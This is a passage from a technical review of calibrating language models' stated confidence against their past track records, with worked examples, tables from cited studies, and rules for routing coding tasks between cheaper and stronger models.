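In a single session, separate counts for each subject did worse for four of the five models, even though every label was correct. With all the sessions combined, the counts did better for all five. The advantage was small for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro because their accuracy differed by only five or six points from subject to subject on average.

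With the users' actual feedback, a single average still beat counts for 17 of the 18 models even after the sessions were combined, partly because users commented more readily on some results than on others. In their areas of expertise, users confirmed 90% of Qwen2.5-7B's right answers but explicitly corrected only 41% of its wrong ones, so its accuracy was 17 points higher on answers with a usable label than on all its answers. For Qwen-Max, accuracy was instead lower on labeled answers (50%) than overall (79%), because the sorting program didn't recognize common confirmations such as "that was accurate".

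A better sorting program would recover some of this feedback. Yin and colleagues estimate that the original rules found only 22% of the replies that contained a verdict, while an expanded set found 73%. With the expanded rules, the overall average was the best of the five feedback methods for 11 models, down from 14 with the original rules. A programmer can avoid the problem by using tests that record a pass or a failure for every job.

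### Scoring against the same few answers

The profile score measures how well an estimate matches a model's accuracy on the answers in that session, not the model's underlying success rate. An exact count of the correct answers therefore scores 1.0. If a session has two questions in a subject, the model's accuracy on them can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so even someone who knew its true success rate would usually miss the actual accuracy. These are the average profile scores for such a subject.

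| Estimate | True success rate 90% | True success rate 60% |
|---|---|---|
| The true success rate | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Exact count of the two answers | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An estimate that matches the exact count gets a perfect score, but if that count is 50% or 0%, it is a terrible forecast of the next answer by a model with a 90% success rate. When the true rate is 60%, a constant estimate of 50% scores better than the true rate, because absolute error favors the middle of a coarse scale. Three of the four models whose self-ratings scored worse than the constant had accuracies between 42% and 61%, where the constant is hard to beat. Profile scores are also hard to compare between models. GLM-5's 0.904 is close to the best anyone could expect without seeing the answers, while 0.74 might be equally good for a much weaker model.

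### Predicting answers to new questions

A programmer needs an estimate that predicts whether a model will succeed at future jobs. Yin and colleagues tested such estimates on six small Qwen models running as agents with tools. The first four questions in each subject provided the record, and the next four tested the forecasts. The table gives the forecasts' average absolute error, so lower is better.

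| Model | One overall rate | Self-rating | Count per subject, without tools | Count per subject, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.190 | 0.446 | 0.258 | 0.308 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.237 | 0.252 | 0.346 | 0.285 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.233 | 0.248 | 0.267 | 0.254 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.242 | 0.216 | 0.384 | 0.190 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.166 | 0.211 | 0.197 | 0.167 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.206 | 0.217 | 0.267 | 0.171 |

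Counts by subject beat the overall rate for only two of the six models, and self-ratings beat it for one. Four questions are too few to measure a success rate. Bad feedback can't explain the result, because all the labels were correct this time.

Each subject also had only four test questions. Even someone who knew that the true rate in a subject was 80% would have an average error of 0.16 when predicting the score on four questions. Predictions from the overall rate had errors between 0.166 and 0.242, which left little room for any method to show an advantage. The finding is good evidence against trusting four results per subject, but it doesn't show whether forty would help.

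Subject-level records of the same models answering without tools were less accurate predictors than the overall success rate every time, and less accurate than records with tools for five of the six models. For Qwen3-4B, the error was twice as large. Subject-level records from before an agent gained its tools can therefore predict its success less accurately than the overall rate alone.

### Nine contracts with a dollar at stake

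A model could also learn from its results by becoming more careful about which work it accepts, even if its estimates for each subject don't improve. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models nine Python tasks in sequence, each as a work contract. Before each task, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and earned a dollar for success or lost a dollar for failure. The model could see all earlier offers, decisions and results. The prompt also described an earlier failure on an accepted contract as a sign of overconfidence.

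The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. The average profit per contract offered is then

0.5 × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted)

Accepting every task or declining every task earns nothing on average, and perfect judgment earns 50 cents. To make money, the model therefore needs some ability to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, beyond knowing the 50% base rate.

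Many of the larger models became more selective over the nine contracts, and profits rose greatly for the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth one. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. The stronger models tended to learn more, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

Better ranking explains little of the rise in profits. AUROC improved slightly for most models, did not improve for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell for several smaller ones. To see how profit can rise without better ranking, suppose a model accepts any contract on which it gives itself at least a 70% chance of success. It states 85% for half of the contracts and can solve 70% of them, and it states 75% for the other half and can solve 30% of them.

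| | Stated confidence | Contracts accepted | Average profit per contract offered | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before it sees failures | 85% or 75% | All | $0 | 0.70 |
| After lowering every estimate by 10 points | 75% or 65% | The better half | $0.20 | 0.70 |

The model's ranking is the same in both rows. It is still overconfident in the second row, with an average estimate of 70% and a true rate of 50%, but its estimates are lower and now fall on both sides of its threshold. Similarly, in the experiment, acceptance rates fell much more than stated confidence did, and every model's average estimate stayed above 50%.

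The models' decisions followed their stated confidence. Barkan and colleagues grouped decisions by how much the model had earned so far and found the confidence threshold in each group that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. Maximizing average profit would mean accepting any contract with stated confidence above 50%, but the models' thresholds were higher, which the researchers interpret as risk aversion. The high thresholds could also come from the prompt's instruction to decline contracts the models weren't confident about, or from the models discounting their own stated confidence. Whatever the cause, they partly made up for inflated confidence.

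Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about learning from a record. Models saw results only for contracts they accepted, so a selective model saw a higher success rate than it would have had across all contracts. In the example above, the model would see a 70% success rate after becoming selective. This skewed record may explain some of the remaining overconfidence. The tasks were also ones that either all the original models had solved or all had failed, so a model could rank them by general difficulty without knowing its own particular strengths. Programmers choosing between models care more about tasks on which the models differ.

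### A summary of past results in the prompt

Barkan and colleagues kept the whole history in the model's context. Giving the model a short record of an earlier test before each new question takes less compute. *Credence Calibration Game?* (Fang, Zhao and Cheng, 2025) tried this with four open models, using a game originally designed to train people's judgment. The model answered practice questions with a confidence between 50% and 99%, and received a score after each one. The prompt for new questions then included the model's accuracy, average confidence and total score, and whether it had been overconfident or underconfident.

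These are some of the results with a scoring rule that punishes confident mistakes heavily.

| Model and test | ECE without and with the record | AUROC without and with the record | Accuracy without and with the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, MMLU-Pro | 0.599, 0.532 | 0.523, 0.593 | 38.7%, 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU-Pro | 0.517, 0.410 | 0.549, 0.611 | 44.6%, 41.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, TriviaQA | 0.176, 0.089 | 0.620, 0.647 | 80.3%, 81.2% |
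| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.453, 0.345 | 0.685, 0.624 | 49.6%, 50.1% |

ECE fell in all eight combinations of model and test. AUROC rose in six and fell for the two Qwen models on TriviaQA. Accuracy dropped by one to four points in most cases, so the record may have distracted the models from the questions. All four models remained very overconfident on MMLU-Pro. The Brier score was not clearly better than that of a constant forecast equal to the model's accuracy in any of the eight combinations.

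The models probably responded more to being told they were overconfident than to the scores. Fang and colleagues also tried a rule with equal rewards and penalties, which rewards overstating confidence. A model with a 70% chance of being right expects 0.7 × 49 − 0.3 × 49 = 19.6 points for stating 70%, but 0.7 × 99 − 0.3 × 99 = 39.6 points for stating 99%. A model trying to maximize its score should therefore have become more confident. But this rule also lowered ECE in all eight combinations, sometimes by more than the rule with heavy penalties did.

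The number of practice questions also mattered less than it should have. For Qwen2.5-7B, five questions lowered ECE about as much as fifty. In one sample record, a model had answered four of five questions correctly with an average confidence of 86%, and the game labeled it overconfident. A six-point gap after five questions could easily be due to chance. A programmer should include such verdicts in a prompt only when there are enough results to support them.

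In a later version of the paper, retitled *REHEARSE*, the practice questions are about common misconceptions, which tend to make models overconfident. A record from those questions lowered average ECE from 0.311 to 0.279 across four models and three tests. Asking the models to reason step by step, without any record, lowered it to 0.166 and made them more accurate. Using both lowered it to 0.130. But for gpt-oss-20b on school mathematics problems, where the model was already well calibrated, the record alone raised ECE from 0.011 to 0.049, probably by making the model underconfident about problems it usually solves.

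Fang and colleagues show the model the same record before every question, so the record can't indicate which new questions resemble the model's past failures. Xiao and colleagues retrieve similar past results for each question, which can provide that information.

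## Combining verbalized confidence with a track record

The cheap model's stated confidence that it will fix a bug is 95%, and the programmer's log shows that the model has fixed 60% of bugs like this one. A good combined estimate would start from the 60% and adjust it only for what the 95% reveals about this particular bug. The simplest method needs only these two numbers. Others need hundreds of past tasks for which the programmer recorded both the model's stated confidence and the result.

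### A weighted average

combined estimate = w × stated confidence + (1 − w) × success rate in the log

With equal weights (w = 0.5), the result is 78%. That figure is misleading because the 95% goes into the average unadjusted. If the model states about 95% for nearly every bug, the best estimate is still 60%.

Averaging also fails when the model is less confident than usual. Suppose its logged success rate is 60%, and it normally states 95% but now states 80%. The drop is probably a bad sign, but the average of 80% and 60% is 70%, which is still above the success rate. If even the model's lowest stated confidence is above its success rate, no choice of w can bring the estimate below that rate.

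### One correction for all tasks

If the log includes past confidence statements, the programmer can correct the 95% before using it, for example with Platt scaling. Two more flexible methods are *histogram binning*, which replaces each stated confidence with the success rate of past tasks in the same confidence bin, and *isotonic regression*, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as stated confidence rises.

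Histogram binning and isotonic regression can follow the data more closely than Platt scaling, so they are more likely to fit noise when the log is small. The histogram method in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) requires at least ten results in each bin, but isotonic regression has no such safeguard. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) compared four kinds of correction and also found isotonic regression unstable on small sets. Platt scaling had the lowest error in five of six comparisons. For confidence expressed in words, though, it barely differed from histogram binning, with a calibration error of 0.109 compared with 0.110.

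A ratio is simpler still. Armstrong (2026), in *MARGIN*, multiplies each new statement by a factor:

corrected confidence = stated confidence × (recent accuracy / average stated confidence)

If a model's stated confidence has averaged 90% and it has succeeded 60% of the time, the factor is 0.60/0.90, or 0.67, and a new stated confidence of 95% becomes 63%. MARGIN calculates both averages as moving averages and keeps a separate factor for each third of the confidence scale. When a third contains few results, MARGIN moves its factor toward the model's overall factor.

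None of these corrections improves the ranking of tasks much. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) fitted Platt curves to verbalized confidence for 22 combinations of model and task, and the order of the tasks did not change in any of them.

A correction fitted to one mix of tasks can also be wrong for another. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) found that calibration error was roughly three to four times as high for code in whole repositories as for self-contained functions. Between 45% and 82% of the increase came from patches that failed to build, which counted as insecure regardless of the model's confidence. A correction fitted to self-contained functions would probably leave much of the error on repository code.

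### A correction for each category

The obvious remedy is to fit a separate curve for each category. Lin, Liu and colleagues did this for 14 open models in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026). They grouped similar bugs into clusters, fitted a Platt curve to each cluster using 1,917 bugs in total, and tested the curves on 777 others. They measured confidence from token probabilities instead of a number stated by the model.

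The best signal was the lowest token probability in the patch. When success meant an exact match to the human fix, separate curves lowered ECE for 12 of the 14 models but lowered the Brier score for only seven. Lin and colleagues call the gains on bug repair marginal but report larger gains on revising code in response to review comments, where a single curve had generally left ECE above 0.14.

Separate curves require every task to belong to one category, but a bug can be large, involve a database and be written in Python. *Multicalibration* asks a forecast to be calibrated within every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. For each group g and each forecast value p, it requires that

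success rate among tasks in g with forecast p = p

The usual algorithm takes each combination of group and forecast value and multiplies its share of tasks by the squared gap between its forecast and its success rate. It replaces the forecast with the observed success rate in the combination where this product is largest, and repeats this until all the gaps are small. Each replacement lowers the Brier score on the fitting data by exactly that product.

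Suppose the starting forecast is 60% for every bug, half the bugs are large, and the model fixes 40% of the large ones and 80% of the small ones. Lowering the forecast to 40% for large bugs reduces the Brier score by 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02, and raising it to 80% for small bugs reduces the score by another 0.02. The score falls from 0.24 to 0.20.

Later replacements may be based on only a few tasks, in which case the algorithm fits noise. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, the basic algorithm had a worse Brier score than a single curve on all six question sets. On MMLU, it scored 0.252 and the single curve scored 0.228. An improved version corrects wider ranges of confidence at once and stops when the error on separate validation data stops falling. It scored 0.225 on MMLU, and its advantage over the single curve was less than 0.005 on every set.

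Groups helped more in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, October 2026). They asked Qwen3-8B whether its own answer was correct and took the probability it assigned to "True". They corrected this probability with one histogram for all questions, then with topic groups, and finally with groups based on the model's chain of thought as well. The table shows Brier scores on new questions. The constant forecast is calculated from the model's accuracy on each set.

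| Forecast | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected probability of "True" | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Constant equal to the model's accuracy | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |
| One correction for all questions | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Correction by topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Correction by topic and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

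On the first two sets, applying one correction to all questions barely beats the constant forecast, though it is a large improvement on the uncorrected confidence. Grouping questions by topic then helps on all four sets. It is unclear how much of that gain comes from the topics alone, because the comparison doesn't include a forecast based only on each topic's success rate.

To form the reasoning groups, another model answers ten yes-or-no questions about the chain of thought, such as whether it expresses uncertainty. These groups reveal overconfidence and underconfidence that cancel out within a topic. Among computer security answers with a topic-corrected confidence between 70% and 80%, about 75% were right, as forecast. But only 50% were right when the model had considered several plausible answers in its chain of thought, compared with 91% of the rest. The groups are available only after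 the model has reasoned about the question, so the programmer can use them to decide whether to check an answer, but not to avoid paying for the attempt.

### One regression on the statement and the category

Logistic regression can use both signals without a separate curve for each category:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × log(v / (1 − v))

Here v is the stated confidence and p is the estimated chance of success. The level a differs between categories, while the slope b is the same for all of them. If b is zero, the programmer should ignore the stated confidence and use the track record. The formula doesn't work for a stated confidence of 100%, so the programmer has to cap it at, say, 99%.

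Suppose the slope is 0.5, and each category's level is set so that when the model states its usual 90%, the estimate equals the category's past success rate.

| Success rate in the category | After a statement of 95% | After a statement of 90% | After a statement of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69% | 60% | 43% |
| 40% | 49% | 40% | 25% |

When the model's stated confidence is unusually low, the estimate now falls below its past success rate. Averaging the two couldn't do this when the stated confidence was still higher than the success rate.

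With twelve categories, this regression has 13 numbers to estimate, compared with 24 for twelve Platt curves. A common guideline is to have at least ten cases of the rarer outcome for each predictor, and *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) applies it to its own regressions. Eleven category differences and one slope make twelve predictors, so the programmer would need about 120 failures, or a log of about 300 bugs if the model fails 40% of the time.

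Estimates from smaller logs need shrinkage, which *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (2024) builds into a hierarchical regression. However, *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) warns that borrowing results from other skills can bias an agent's record, and that choosing one agent for all tasks is hard to beat when the agents aren't specialized.

The shared slope may be wrong too. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) found that verbalized confidence from 33 models on MMLU distinguished right answers from wrong ones best in applied professional knowledge and worst in formal reasoning and natural science. A model's stated confidence may therefore deserve more weight on a medical question than on a proof. But the results for individual models were too unreliable to interpret, so a programmer with one model and a modest log probably can't estimate a slope for each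 subject.

Stated confidence may often add little to a track record. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) tested how well self-ratings from 12 models predicted correctness after accounting for outside ratings of each task's difficulty. Adding stated confidence explained only about one more percentage point of the variation in correctness, on both standard and hard tasks. Difficulty ratings separate easy tasks from hard ones, as a track record can, but they aren't a track record.

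### The record as a prior and the statement as evidence

A programmer can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a model's statement of confidence should change the estimate of success, without fitting a curve. The programmer starts with the success rate in the log, then compares how often the model makes such a statement when it succeeds with how often it does so when it fails.

Suppose the model states at least 90% confidence on 80% of the bugs it fixes and on 60% of the bugs it fails to fix. In a log of 100 bugs with a 60% success rate, the counts are as follows.

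| Statement | Fixed | Not fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 48 | 24 | 67% |
| Less than 90% | 12 | 16 | 43% |

The same calculation in odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, is

new odds = old odds × (rate of the statement on successes / rate on failures)

A 60% success rate means odds of 1.5. If the model states high confidence on 80% of its successes and 60% of its failures, a statement of high confidence multiplies those odds by 0.8 / 0.6 to give 2, or a 67% chance of success. A statement of lower confidence multiplies them by 0.2 / 0.4 to give 0.75, or 43%. The statement of high confidence changes the estimate less because the model also makes it on most of its failures.

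To compare this with the other methods, suppose every high statement in the log is 95% and every lower one is 80%.

| Method | After 95% | After 80% | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 95% | 80% | 0.325 |
| Average with weight 0.6 on the statement | 81% | 72% | 0.267 |
| Plain average | 78% | 70% | 0.258 |
| Record alone | 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| Ratio correction | 63% | 53% | 0.232 |
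| Bayesian update | 67% | 43% | 0.229 |

Both averages do worse than the record alone, even though the statements are informative. Using them well improves the estimate only slightly. The statements in this example have an AUROC of 0.60, similar to what Kaddour and colleagues found for coding agents.

For this log, histogram binning would give the same 67% and 43%, since both methods use the same counts. The Bayesian update is more useful for applying those counts to a category with few past statements. If the model has fixed 30% of the bugs in such a category, a statement of high confidence raises the estimate to 36% and one of lower confidence reduces it to 18%.

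This assumes that the model states high confidence equally often in every category among its successes, and likewise among its failures. If the stated confidence mostly reflects the category, the update counts the category twice. For example, the invented model stated 95% for every easy task and succeeded on 90% of them, and stated 85% for every hard task and succeeded on 40%. Over all tasks, it stated 95% on 69% of its successes and 14% of its failures, so a statement of 95% looks like strong evidence of success. Updating each category's success rate on this evidence would raise the estimate for easy tasks from the correct 90% to 98%, and lower the estimate for hard tasks from the correct 40% to 19%. Calculating how often the model makes each statement separately within each category avoids the mistake but requires more data.

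Even without categories, 100 bugs are barely enough to measure the two rates. If we treat the 60% record as exact, the 95% interval for the estimate after a statement of high confidence runs from about 60%, which would mean the statement adds no information to the record, to about 73%.

### MetaCogAgent

In *MetaCogAgent*, Wang and Shu (2026) tested the weighted average directly in a system that decides whether an agent should attempt a task or pass it on. The three agents are all GPT-4, each instructed to focus on reasoning, retrieval or coding. The system assigns them tasks in turn, regardless of content.

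Before starting a task, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100. It is prompted to consider whether the task matches its expertise, how certain it is about the approach, and whether it knows enough. The system also tracks a moving average of each agent's success rate on each of five skills, and uses a language model to label each task with a skill. The combined estimate weights the stated confidence at 0.6 and the track record at 0.4.

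If the estimate reaches 0.5, the agent does the task. Otherwise, the other two agents estimate their own chances in the same way, and the one with the higher estimate takes over. If neither reaches 0.5, all three agents solve the task and the system takes a weighted vote. Wang and Shu also added a rule for disagreement. When the statement and the record differ by more than 0.3, the agent needs a higher estimate to proceed:

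threshold = 0.5 + 0.2 × difference

They tested the system on 700 tasks, with 120 for each skill and 100 that mix skills. It got 82.4% right, compared with 65.3% for a single GPT-4 and 77.1% for a majority vote among the three agents. The next table shows how accuracy changed with the weight on stated confidence.

| Weight on stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No verbalized confidence | 78.1% |
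| 0.3 | 79.4% |
| 0.5 | 81.8% |
| 0.6 | 82.4% |
| 0.7 | 81.6% |
| 0.9 | 78.7% |

Using both signals appears to do about four points better than relying almost entirely on either one, but each result comes from a single run. The drop from 82.4% to 78.1% is 30 tasks, about twice the standard error if the two runs are treated as independent samples. The differences between weights of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 are only four to six tasks and may well be noise. The chosen weight of 0.6, the chosen threshold and the chosen speed of the moving average were also each the best on the same 700 tasks that produced the headline result, so Wang and Shu probably picked these settings after seeing those results.

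Without delegation, each agent does the tasks it receives in turn, which is also how the study describes its round-robin baseline. Yet the version without delegation got 77.3% right and the baseline got 61.8%. Perhaps some other part of the system, such as the vote, was still active, but the study gives no explanation. An unexplained difference of 15 points makes the four-point effect of verbalized confidence weak evidence.

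The setup also limits what the result could show about other systems. GPT-4 wrote the tasks, which two people then checked, and it both produced and graded the open-ended answers. The agents differ only in their instructions, and the rating prompt covers expertise that those instructions describe. An agent with coding instructions could therefore give a history question a low rating based on its instructions alone, without any information about its real success rate. The cheap and strong models in the bug example have no such descriptions of their expertise.

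The disagreement rule can let an agent proceed even when its stated confidence is far above its track record. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence on a task that needs a skill where its past success rate is 30%. The combined estimate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. The difference of 0.6 between the stated confidence and the record raises the threshold only to 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.62, so the agent still proceeds, although it has failed 70% of such tasks.

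When the stated confidence exceeds the record by more than 0.3, the rule is equivalent to weighting the stated confidence by 0.4 and the record by 0.6, and keeping the threshold at 0.5. An agent that always states 90% will therefore proceed whenever its record is above about 23%. When the record is higher, the weights become 0.8 for the stated confidence and 0.2 for the record.

### Comparisons with the record alone

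Very few studies fit a combination of verbalized confidence and a track record and then test it on new tasks. MetaCogAgent has no separate test set, and the studies of clusters and topics used token probabilities instead of verbalized confidence. Armstrong's MARGIN comes closest, because it uses verbalized confidence, makes each forecast before the result is known, and includes a forecast based on the track record alone.

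Armstrong tested how well several corrections adapted when nine models moved from easy programming tasks (HumanEval) to hard ones (BigCodeBench), or from science and mathematics questions in MMLU to business questions in MMLU-Pro. Another test started 18 models on BigCodeBench with no earlier results. The estimate from the record alone was each model's accuracy over its last 200 results. These are the ECEs.

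| Forecast | HumanEval to BigCodeBench | MMLU to MMLU-Pro | BigCodeBench only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.668 | 0.187 | 0.727 |
| MARGIN | 0.130 | 0.029 | 0.130 |
| Platt scaling, updated after each result | 0.153 | 0.032 | 0.093 |
| Record alone | 0.435 | 0.069 | 0.043 |

MARGIN did far better than the record after the tasks changed, probably mostly because it gives old results less weight. BigCodeBench had only 144 usable tasks, so the record's window of 200 results still contained old, easy ones at the end of the test. MARGIN's moving average has an effective sample size of about 49. When Armstrong slowed it down by a factor of eight, MARGIN's ECE on the same change of tasks rose to 0.47, slightly worse than the record's. When the tasks didn't change, the record alone had the lowest ECE of the four.

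The track record also has an advantage on ECE, because any nearly constant forecast scores well on ECE if it is close to the average success rate. A better test would give both methods the same memory and compare their Brier scores and their AUROCs within each category.

On BigCodeBench, models with higher average confidence tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.69 across the 18 models), so stated confidence needs correcting before anyone uses it to compare models. When exactly one of two models had solved a task, it was the more confident one 42% of the time before MARGIN's correction and 63% after. Much of that improvement could come from knowing which models are better overall, which a plain track record also shows.

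MARGIN depends on having the result of every model's attempt. When Armstrong updated only the model with the highest corrected confidence on each task, ECE on BigCodeBench rose by 0.30 to 0.34.

### What a disagreement can mean

Wang and Shu treat a large gap between the two estimates as a sign that the agent may be facing an unfamiliar kind of task. That is possible, but a gap of 30 points is normal for a model whose stated confidence is 90% and whose success rate is 60%. The programmer should first check whether the gap is larger than the model's usual gap in the same category. If it isn't, the programmer can't learn anything about this bug from it.

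An unusual gap has several possible explanations, and the programmer can check most of them in the log or the prompt.

| Possible explanation | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The log has too few results | Calculate the interval. Three successes in ten tasks fit a true rate anywhere from 11% to 61%. |
| The record is out of date | Look for a change of model version or tools, and compare recent results with older ones. |
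| The task is in the wrong category | Read the past tasks that most resemble it. |
| The model and the log define success differently | Compare the wording of the request with the tests. |
| The task is easier or harder than most in its category | See whether unusual statements in this category have predicted results before. |

Only the last explanation would justify trusting the model over its record, and the programmer can't confirm it in advance from a single task. The programmer can only check whether such statements have been right more often than the record in the past. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* found that verbalized confidence was better at predicting whether a model would stand by an answer or abstain than whether the answer was right. An unusually high number may therefore mean only that the model has settled on an approach.

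Some disagreements are easy to resolve by experiment. If the model's stated confidence is 95% in a category where it has fixed three bugs out of ten, and the project has good tests, the programmer can let it try and add the result to the log. If a bad patch could reach customers before anyone noticed, the 30% record is the safer guide until the programmer has logged enough attempts with high stated confidence to see how often they succeed.

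## Using the two estimates to route tasks

Even with a perfect estimate of the cheap model's chance of success, the programmer can't decide whether to pay for the strong model without also knowing how much better it would do on the same task and what that improvement is worth.

### When passing a task on pays

Let p_cheap and p_strong be the two models' chances of success on a task, V the value of a success, and C the extra cost of the strong model. Leaving out the cost they share, the cheap model is worth p_cheap × V on average and the strong one p_strong × V − C. The strong model is the better choice when

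(p_strong − p_cheap) × V > C

If a failure causes damage, V is the value of a success minus the value of a failure. UniRoute, the cluster-based router, uses the same rule with λ = 1 / V.

Suppose a fix is worth $10, the strong model costs $2 more than the cheap one, and a human expert costs $6 more. The strong model is then worth using only if it raises the chance of success by more than 20 percentage points. The table uses the success rates assumed earlier for small and large bugs, and adds a bug in the driver for an undocumented device, which neither model handles well. Each entry gives the chance of success and the average value after subtracting the extra cost.

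| Bug | Cheap model | Strong model | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80%, $8.00 | 95%, $7.50 | 95%, $3.50 |
| Large | 40%, $4.00 | 70%, $5.00 | 95%, $3.50 |
| Undocumented device | 10%, $1.00 | 15%, −$0.50 | 95%, $3.50 |

The cheap model is least likely to fix the device bug, but passing that bug to the strong model would cost $2 for an improvement worth 50 cents. The bug should go to the expert, or stay with the cheap model if no expert is available. With only the two models to choose from, no threshold on the cheap model's confidence routes all three bugs correctly, because any threshold that sends the large bug, at 40%, to the strong model also sends the device bug, at 10%. MetaCogAgent avoids part of this problem by asking the other agents for their estimates before it hands a task over.

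The rule changes slightly once the cheap model has made an attempt. Its cost is already spent, so C becomes the full price of the strong model, and p_cheap becomes the chance that this particular patch works. A cascade therefore pays for two attempts at every task it passes on. If the cheap model keeps a share k of the tasks, the average cost per task is

cheap price + (1 − k) × strong price

This is lower than the strong model's price only if k is greater than the cheap model's price divided by the strong model's price. If the cheap model costs a third as much, the cascade saves money only when the cheap model keeps more than a third of the tasks.

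### When confidence alone is enough

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that the same kind of rule is optimal for a pair of classifiers. The system should call the second classifier when its chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than c, the cost of the call in units of success. In the bug example, c is 0.2. The loss from a wrong decision is the difference between c and the gain in the chance of being right, so mistakes on close cases hardly matter. Keeping the large bug on the cheap model loses $1, and passing the device bug on to the other model loses $1.50.

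Most cascades use only the first model's confidence. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that this works as well as the full rule if tasks gain more from being passed on the less likely the first model is to succeed on them. This condition holds when the second model has the same chance of success on every task. It also holds for the small and large bugs, where the gains are 15 and 30 points. It fails when the device bug is included, because the first model is least likely to fix that bug but passing it on gains only five points.

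They name three situations in which confidence alone can do badly:

- The second model is a specialist. If it is good only at database bugs, low confidence on a graphics bug is no reason to call it.
- Some of the recorded answers are wrong. If a project's tests fail at random on certain bugs, both models will appear to fail, and the extra spending achieves nothing.
- The tasks have changed, so the first model's confidence no longer matches its results.

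In these situations, rules trained on the past results of both models did significantly better. One of them predicts a score that is 1 if only the second model is right, −1 if only the first is right, and 0 otherwise. Training it requires results from both models on the same tasks, which an ordinary log doesn't contain.

Later, Kotte (2026) proved in *UCCI* that a confidence threshold gives the lowest cost if the second, larger model's accuracy doesn't depend on which queries it receives, and if two milder assumptions hold. Kotte tested the first assumption on models that had to extract details such as the camera and lens from search queries in a photo management system. On a score that penalizes both missed and invented details, a 12-billion-parameter model got 0.932 on all queries and 0.928 on those that a 4-billion-parameter model had passed to it, so the assumption nearly held.

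Kotte reports that routing cost 31% less than using the large model alone, with a slightly lower score of 0.91. But the cost formula counts only the large model's cost for queries passed on to it, although the small model has to answer first to produce its confidence. The reported costs imply that about 53% of queries went to the large model. Counting both attempts reduces the saving to about 13%.

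Kotte used a difference between token probabilities as the confidence signal and recalibrated it with isotonic regression on 22,500 past results. Kotte attributes most of the benefit to this recalibration. But like Platt scaling, isotonic regression never reverses the order of two queries ranked by confidence, so it makes a threshold easier to choose but doesn't help identify better queries to pass on.

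### One model and four procedures

Routing can also mean choosing how much work one model puts into a task. In *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b try 4,181 competition mathematics problems with each of four procedures. The model answered directly, corrected its own work, split the work between a planner, an executor and a reviewer, or ran as several agents that shared candidate solutions and approved each other's answers. Because every procedure ran on every problem, the researchers could work out what any policy for choosing among the four would have achieved.

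The simplest policy uses a track record by difficulty. The benchmark assigns each problem one of ten difficulty levels, and for each level the policy uses the procedure that was most often the cheapest successful one on past problems. The second policy, a "self-confidence gate", uses the model's own estimate of its chance of solving the problem in one direct attempt. If the estimate is at least 70%, the model answers directly, and otherwise it corrects its own work. In the third policy, the model reads the problem and picks a procedure.

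The table shows results on 423 problems set aside for testing. The last column is the success rate expected if procedures were assigned at random with the same average number of tokens. It is calculated from the results of the four fixed procedures.

| Policy | Solved | Tokens per problem | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 56.3% | 18,200 | |
| Always self-correct | 78.5% | 47,600 | |
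| Always use planner, executor and reviewer | 84.9% | 401,900 | |
| Always use group deliberation | 88.9% | 622,100 | |
| Record by difficulty level | 65.0% | 28,900 | 64.4% |
| Self-confidence gate | 78.0% | 45,000 | 76.5% |
| Model names the procedure | 73.8% | 71,300 | 78.9% |
| Model names the procedure, knowing the costs | 78.3% | 88,600 | 79.2% |
| Cheapest successful procedure, chosen in hindsight | 92.4% | 101,100 | 79.5% |

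Yang and colleagues emphasize that the gate solved about as many problems as the model-chosen routes, or more, with far fewer tokens. But always self-correcting solved 78.5% with 47,600 tokens, and the gate used 5% fewer tokens than that and solved two fewer problems. Routing by the difficulty record did barely better than random assignment, and letting the model name a procedure did worse. Choosing self-correction every time, based only on each procedure's overall success rate and token use, would have done about as well as the gate without asking the model anything.

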